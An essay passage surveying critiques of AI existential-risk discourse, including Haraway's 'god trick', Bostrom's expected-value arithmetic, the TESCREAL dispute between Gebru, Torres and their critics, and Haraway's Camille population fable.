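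The academic literature has a similar problem, according to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases and found 233 items, of which they kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that didn't fit. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. Computer scientists and engineers wrote most of the papers, and Bostrom was a favourite philosopher. Almost none discussed the chips, money and politics that any future AI depends on.

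Probability estimates were very common. One paper gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive within a few years, and another argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues say that such figures carry an "aura of perceived objectivity" and turn their authors into experts on the future. They advise readers to ask who is speaking, and for whom. They don't cite Haraway, but their complaint about numbers is very close to her critique of the god trick.

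Their sample is evidence of how academics write, but much weaker evidence of whether AI is dangerous. They left out the blogs, books and commentaries where much of the debate takes place, and they acknowledge that critics also seem to publish elsewhere. They still conclude that the feared futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible paths that policymakers must put first, but a study of assumptions and rhetoric can't establish that.

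*AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (2024) extends an argument that Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches at the Open University in Britain, began in 2019. Ali uses "the World" to mean the system of Western dominance that grew up after Columbus's voyage of 1492, and "White Crisis" to mean the anxiety white people feel when others challenge that dominance. He reads AI as an apocalyptic response to that anxiety. If he is right, "existential risk" is partly a name for one group's fear of losing its place, which the group mistakes for the end of the world.

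Ali also writes of a "God-spot", which sounds like Haraway's phrase but comes from his reading of the jurist Carl Schmitt and concerns power rather than a claim to see. It is the place of a ruler who stands above the law, and Ali suggests that AI is moving into it. His case rests on a long history of race and religion. That history may explain why some people find the apocalypse easy to imagine, but it doesn't establish what motivates a particular researcher. Literal extinction would also kill the people whom the system of 1492 oppressed.

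### Can a claim about everyone be accountable?

Defenders of Bostrom's sum can say that it expresses moral impartiality, not omniscience. Someone who thinks a stranger's life matters as much as a friend's is making a claim about how to treat people, and needn't pretend to see the world from above. Universal claims can also be made without a sum. One paper in the Karlsruhe sample would base AI safety on rights, such as the right to life and the right not to be tortured, which apply to everyone and need no common scale of value.

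This reply only partly supports Bostrom's argument. An impartial person can treat all existing people alike and still deny that failing to create a person is as great a loss as letting one die. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because billions of people would go unborn. On her view, the table should include only its first row.

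The figure in that row is small only because the assumed reduction in risk is so small. A policy that lowered the chance of extinction by one full percentage point would save 80 million living people in expectation. Anyone who thinks AI has a several percent chance of killing everyone can therefore argue for action without mentioning unborn generations. Most of the objections to Bostrom's calculation then no longer apply, though the probability is still open to dispute.

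Numbers can make such disputes easier. The claim that AI "might" be dangerous could hardly turn out false, but others can check an estimate of "5 percent within a few years" and ask where it came from. Thorstad, for example, in a paper that is also in the Karlsruhe sample, attacks the assumption that machine intelligence will grow faster and faster, citing physical limits on chips and falling research productivity. He may turn out to be wrong, but evidence can bear on the dispute. Bareis and colleagues are right that a bare percentage impresses people more than it should, but writers can address this by giving their reasoning and the range of uncertainty along with the figure.

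Haraway would probably ask for the same, since she accepts strong claims from people who say what position they speak from and answer for what they say. An engineer would meet much of this standard if she wrote that she builds AI systems, that her employer profits from them, and that she sees a one in twenty chance of their killing everyone, and explained why. To meet the rest, she would have to join her view with those of people in other positions, which is hard to do in a field clustered around Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area.

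### One fear and many futures

The charge of speaking for everyone would be somewhat weaker if people far from those places had the same fear. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, warned the European Parliament of the "risk of extinction from AI". But she was repeating the Center for AI Safety's words, so her speech shows that the idea had spread, not that Europeans had arrived at it separately.

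The critics' argument is harder to apply to China. "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warns that the most advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control, and that runaway growth in machine intelligence could threaten human survival. White anxiety is unlikely to explain that warning, though Ali could answer that Chinese writers have borrowed a Western narrative.

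The Commission president's speech and the essay in the party journal show that the fear has reached powerful institutions outside the English-speaking world, including one with little reason to flatter Silicon Valley. They don't show how many people in Europe or China share it. Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments don't either, because they covered only the United States and Britain.

Even if everyone feared extinction, they would not necessarily agree on what a good future is. Cremer and Kemp assume that most people want to avoid extinction, but expect far more disagreement about which futures are worth protecting. For example, a transhumanist sees slower technological progress as a risk, while other people see faster progress as one.

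*The case for reducing existential risks*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, tries to start from what people share. It argues that survival should come first because a civilization that still exists can solve its other problems later. This priority is nearly neutral between futures when the danger is extinction, but the measures that keep a civilization alive also change it. Bostrom has argued that the world may need extreme surveillance and policing everywhere to prevent some catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp observe that some people will welcome this and others will be appalled, and that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. The editors of *Qiushi* and a civil liberties lawyer in California might fear the same AI system but disagree completely about using this kind of surveillance and policing to stop it.

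Cremer and Kemp therefore want researchers to study the probability of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good. They accept that the two questions will overlap, since judging whether a safety measure is proportionate requires some view of the society it would leave behind. They also want a wider public to help decide which risks are worth taking.

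## Haraway's cyborg, transhumanism and the dispute over the TESCREAL label

Haraway rejects transhumanism, though her 1985 manifesto can make her look sympathetic to it. The manifesto welcomes mixtures of human and machine and ends with the line "I would rather be a cyborg than a goddess". Meghan O'Gieblyn reports in The Yale Review that the musician Grimes praised it in December 2025 as "one of the greatest things ever written". Haraway has complained about readers who celebrate the cyborg and forget that it came out of the military economy of the Cold War.

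### Why the cyborg isn't a transhumanist

Haraway discussed the word "posthuman" with the sociologist Nicholas Gane in an interview, *When We Have Never Been Human, What Is to Be Done?* (2006). She had used the word in the manifesto, but said "I've stopped using it". She thought it too easily served people who hoped to find "our next teleological evolutionary stage" through "transhumanist techno-enhancement". A teleological stage is one that history was heading for all along. So she was extending her old objection to salvation history to cover evolution, and denying that the cyborg is destined to become a higher form of life.

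Gane then read her a line from the manifesto, "The machine is us, our processes, an aspect of our embodiment", and asked whether there were any barriers to blending human consciousness with information technology. Haraway said of course there were. She couldn't believe the "techno-idiocy" of people who talk about "downloading human consciousness onto a chip", which transhumanists usually call uploading. When Gane named the roboticist Hans Moravec as an example, she called such talk "techno-masculinism" and said it was hardly worth discussing, except that powerful people turn it into projects.

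Haraway's mockery doesn't show that uploading is impossible. She does give a reason later in the interview, saying that the virtual is material, because it depends on mining, factories and outsourced labour. A transhumanist can agree, since a mind running on a computer would also be physical and need electricity.

Haraway's deeper disagreement is about what a person is. She thinks humans have always existed in partnership with tools, animals and one another, so she sees no self-contained pattern that someone could extract and copy. Zylinska argues much the same about life. Haraway's position is a serious one, but she asserts it in the interview more than she defends it.

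In *A Giant Bumptious Litter*, a 2019 interview with the technology magazine *Logic*, Haraway discussed the techno-utopians around Stewart Brand. Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog* came out of the Bay Area counterculture, and he later became influential in Silicon Valley. "They are not friends. They are not allies," Haraway said, though she avoided calling them enemies in case they could still learn. She said they occupy the position of the god trick and have no idea where they themselves stand. The quotation suits critics of longtermism well, but she was talking about energy and climate, not extinction through AI.

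Haraway also saw in them "an incapacity to mourn and an incapacity to be finite". She meant that they treat whatever is broken as fixable and don't accept that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are final. This criticism fits people who expect biologists to bring extinct animals back, but it is a poor fit for people who study existential risk, who worry about extinction because nobody could undo it.

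She described herself in the same interview as "very pro-technology", but she objects to large, capital-intensive fixes that have little to do with the places where people must live with them. She would rather see engineers, lawyers and people involved in land struggles work out together what a region needs, which might be a new kind of mortgage or a redesigned water system.

### What Gebru and Torres argue

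According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was curating a series on present-day eugenics for the magazine. In 2024 they set out the full argument in the journal *First Monday*. They ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all.

They answer first that the seven movements share members, donors and institutions, and that the later ones grew partly out of the earlier ones. Torres, a former longtermist philosopher, told the writer RU Sirius about first encountering transhumanism in the mid-2000s and about criticizing it in an early paper.

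Eugenicists in the early twentieth century wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent British eugenicist. According to Jaiswal's summary of *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), transhumanism belongs to a second wave of eugenics, which aims to use new technology to achieve the improvement that the first wave sought through breeding.

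On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper from Gebru's institute, DAIR, Gebru and Torres argue that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". They say the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability. They also argue that the builders see AGI as the promised utopia and so rarely ask whether anyone should build it.

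Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test AGI for safety. Their paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, contrasts AGI with systems that have specific uses. Engineers can check a braking system against what brakes are supposed to do, but they have no such standard for a machine that is meant to do everything. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* supports this premise by showing that AI companies define AGI in different ways. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work".

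Whether this last claim is true doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. Testers can check a general system for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, but passing those tests doesn't show that the system is safe in uses nobody thought of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the central figures in the TESCREAL bundle, reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks nobody currently knows how to build an AGI that won't wipe out humanity, and wants research paused indefinitely.

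None of these steps depends on Haraway's ideas. Gebru and Torres's critique parallels hers in its suspicion of promised utopias and of people who won't answer for what they do, but it draws on the history of eugenics and on engineering standards.

### Gleiberman's case for continuity

In *Effective Altruism* (2023), Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, makes a separate argument about just two of the TESCREAL movements, calling effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism".

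She starts with the Extropians of the 1980s and 1990s, libertarians who wanted new technologies as fast as possible. By the late 1990s their politics had become a liability. Bostrom, the sociologist James Hughes and others founded new organizations to make transhumanism respectable. In a 2002 strategy document, Hughes advised transhumanists to drop their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make the technologies safe and available to everyone.

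Gleiberman calls the result "transhumanitarianism" and finds two versions. The first presents transhumanist projects as charity. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns to end ageing, pointed out that more than 100,000 people a day die of causes that hardly ever kill the young, and argued that curing ageing would save more lives than feeding the hungry. The second emphasises the dangers of the same technologies and asks for money to make them safe. She regards this as inoculation, or admitting a project's flaws early so that later criticism does less damage.

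Her main example is Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste". Bostrom estimated that settling the nearby galaxies one second sooner would add more than 10<sup>29</sup> lives, but he concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up settlement. If settled space supported good lives for a billion years, a year's delay would reduce the total by one billionth. A one-percentage-point rise in the risk of losing everything would reduce the expected total by one hundredth, as much as a delay of ten million years.

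Gleiberman finds it paradoxical to warn about technologies while calling for them. The two are consistent on Bostrom's arithmetic, which even favours a very long pause if a pause makes people safer. But the arithmetic rules out never building the technologies, and this is the transhumanist part of the argument.

She shows convincingly that many of the same people have pursued many of the same goals since the 1990s. She finds the Extropians' published aims strikingly similar to the projects that the FTX Future Fund, run by effective altruists, was promoting in 2022. But the Trojan horse claim also requires that these people concealed their aims. Those who changed their emphasis from progress to safety may be hiding their aims or may have become frightened, and the documents fit either explanation. MIRI's campaign for a global "off switch" is hard to explain as a disguise for building superintelligence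 sooner.

### Three complaints about the label

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan defends effective altruists and longtermists but concedes that the label is useful for identifying assumptions that opponents share. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI and Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that descendants of humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

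Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding all of them. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle space, and some people who work to prevent engineered pandemics also give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets.

Torres partly answers this in an article about effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI built as quickly as possible. Torres compares it with effective altruism and writes that "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical". Globaia adds, in a note to its guide, that the paper is about what drives the race to AGI and that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views. With this defence, the label can still describe a shared background, but it can't show what a particular person believes, so it gives no reason to dismiss that person's argument.

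Brennan is less persuasive about what the two sides disagree on. At one point Brennan says the real disagreement is factual, about how likely AI is to cause extinction, but later says it is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like". Brennan also notes that Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation, and asks what would then happen to premature babies who need ventilators. That's a fair question for Torres, but someone can accept the criticism of AGI without giving up ventilators. Brennan never discusses eugenics, although it is the core of Gebru and Torres's paper.

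The objection to Gebru and Torres's eugenics argument is that it infers guilt from ancestry. Huxley's opinions can't settle whether AGI is dangerous or whether a longtermist today is a bigot. Gebru and Torres also say that the old attitudes survive, but this claim needs evidence about today's people and systems. A biased hiring program is weak evidence by itself, because skewed training data would produce one regardless of its makers' attitudes. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, applies the same method to Gebru and Torres, tracing their rhetoric about millenarianism to theological arguments of the early and middle twentieth century. If a tainted or narrow ancestry discredited an idea, it would discredit most ideas, including theirs.

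Haraway's work gives only limited support to the argument that transhumanism is suspect because of its eugenic ancestry. She acknowledges the cyborg's military origins in the manifesto, but writes that illegitimate children are often "exceedingly unfaithful to their origins", and her hope for the cyborg rests on that. She still thinks an inheritance matters, and told Gane that people should ask what they become accountable for once they take theirs seriously. Applied to transhumanism, this would mean asking its supporters how they guard against the eugenicists' errors, and judging their answer.

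The remaining complaint is that the label leaves out futurists on the left. Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, published a reply in 2023 titled "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, has a stake in the dispute because he helped remake transhumanism. He and Sennesh discussed the acronym's flaws, the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and a possible alternative in *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Bungacast.

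Supporters of radical technology can point to a feminist tradition. Shulamith Firestone proposed artificial wombs in 1970, and a more recent collective, the xenofeminists, has tried to update Haraway's manifesto. Gebru and Torres could reply that neither is financing the race to AGI. That reply works if they are only explaining the race, but it doesn't answer someone who wants radical technology under democratic control and finds the whole idea dismissed as eugenics.

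Haraway doesn't settle this dispute in favour of the left futurists either. In an interview with Logic magazine, she defended Firestone as a deeper thinker than her reputation for advocating artificial wombs suggests. But when asked about the xenofeminists, some of whom call themselves her "disobedient daughters", she said "that's not my feminism".

### Five generations of Camille

Critics who cite Haraway against longtermism also have to account for her own long-range story, *The Camille Stories*, the closing chapter of *Staying with the Trouble*. It grew out of a writing workshop at Cerisy, France, in the summer of 2013, where she and two others had to invent a baby and follow it through five generations. They created Camille, one of the "children of compost", whose communities tie each new child to an endangered animal. Camille is tied to the monarch butterfly.

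Another End of the World's *The Children of Compost* (2019) adapts the Camille story for younger readers. The first Camille passes her knowledge to a second, born in 2085. At fifteen, the second Camille becomes responsible for the monarch butterflies and follows them from West Virginia to Mexico, where women in the mountains teach her about their struggle for clean water and a healthy forest. Three more Camilles come after her, so the story runs far past the end of this century.

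In the passage reprinted in UnionDocs' *The Camille Stories*, Haraway writes that the communities must also learn "to radically reduce the pressure of human numbers on earth", which were on course to pass 11 billion by 2100. Elsewhere in the book she hopes that in a couple of hundred years there may again be "2 or 3 billion or so" people.

Sophie Lewis, a feminist writer who counted Haraway as her hero, found this appalling. In *Cthulhu plays no role for me* (Viewpoint Magazine, 2017), she accuses Haraway of "misanthropic populationism". Haraway insists that nobody would be coerced, and Lewis replies that a fable about one small American community does not explain how the population could fall by some eight billion without force. She adds that feminists have good historical reasons to distrust population control, and that by advising people to "make kin not babies", Haraway risks reviving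 the eugenic thinking Haraway herself once attacked.

Lewis is too quick to assume that only force could reduce the population so much. If it fell from 11 billion to 3 billion over two centuries, or about seven generations, each generation would have to be around 83 percent as large as the one before. That takes roughly 1.7 children per woman, when about 2.1 keeps numbers steady. Many rich countries already have lower rates, and no government imposes them. But a world average doesn't show whose births officials would discourage. In the history Lewis has in mind, they discouraged births among the poor and the colonized, and Haraway assumes in her story that this problem would not arise.

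This is an obvious embarrassment for critics of the TESCREAL bundle, since the charge of eugenics can now be made against their own side. Torres, whom Brennan quotes as wanting "lower birthrates, not higher", is partly open to the same charge. Bostrom's calculation assumed only a billion people alive at a time, fewer than Haraway hopes for, so the smaller population is not what separates her from longtermists.

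Haraway and Bostrom use the future differently. Haraway offers Camille as a story for others to change and continue, and attaches no probability to it. She told Gane that she tells big histories all the time but "won't let it be one story". Bostrom wants to rank priorities. But in setting a population target, Haraway also tells people now living how many children to have for the sake of a world they won't see, and a longtermist could reasonably ask why that counts as staying with the present.

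Other readers have found the same tension in her earlier work. Istvan Csicsery-Ronay's *The Cyborg and the Kitchen Sink* (1998) is subtitled "The Salvation Story of No Salvation Story". He saw in the manifesto a utopian dream of global networks for justice and ecological health, and called its cyborg "universal".

### The cyborg after ChatGPT

O'Gieblyn, writing in The Yale Review in July 2026, thinks the cyborg has "entirely lost its disruptive power". In 1985 a creature of flesh and metal was frightening, and feminists could use that fear. Since then companies have sold the idea back to women as self-improvement. She compares a woman with a fitness ring, hormone cream and a mix of pills for concentration to a hamster trying to stay on its wheel, and finds it hard to see her as a rebel who has hacked her own body.

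She proposes the wraith as the monster that suits generative AI, because it passes through barriers and can create a double of a living person without their consent. Sexual deepfakes do this. The most visible feminist response to them has been to demand laws that distinguish real from fake more clearly, which is nearly the opposite of Haraway's "confusion of boundaries".

The part of Haraway's thinking that O'Gieblyn still defends is the call for open-ended stories about the future. She contrasts such stories with language models, which learn from old text and, she argues, steer people towards familiar answers. Learning from old text proves little, since novelists learn from old books too. Her worry about steering is better founded, because millions of people who ask the same system for ideas may end up with similar ones.

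She wants such stories to "serve no obvious instrumental goal". Warnings about extinction or deepfakes can't meet that standard, because people issue them to change what companies and governments do.
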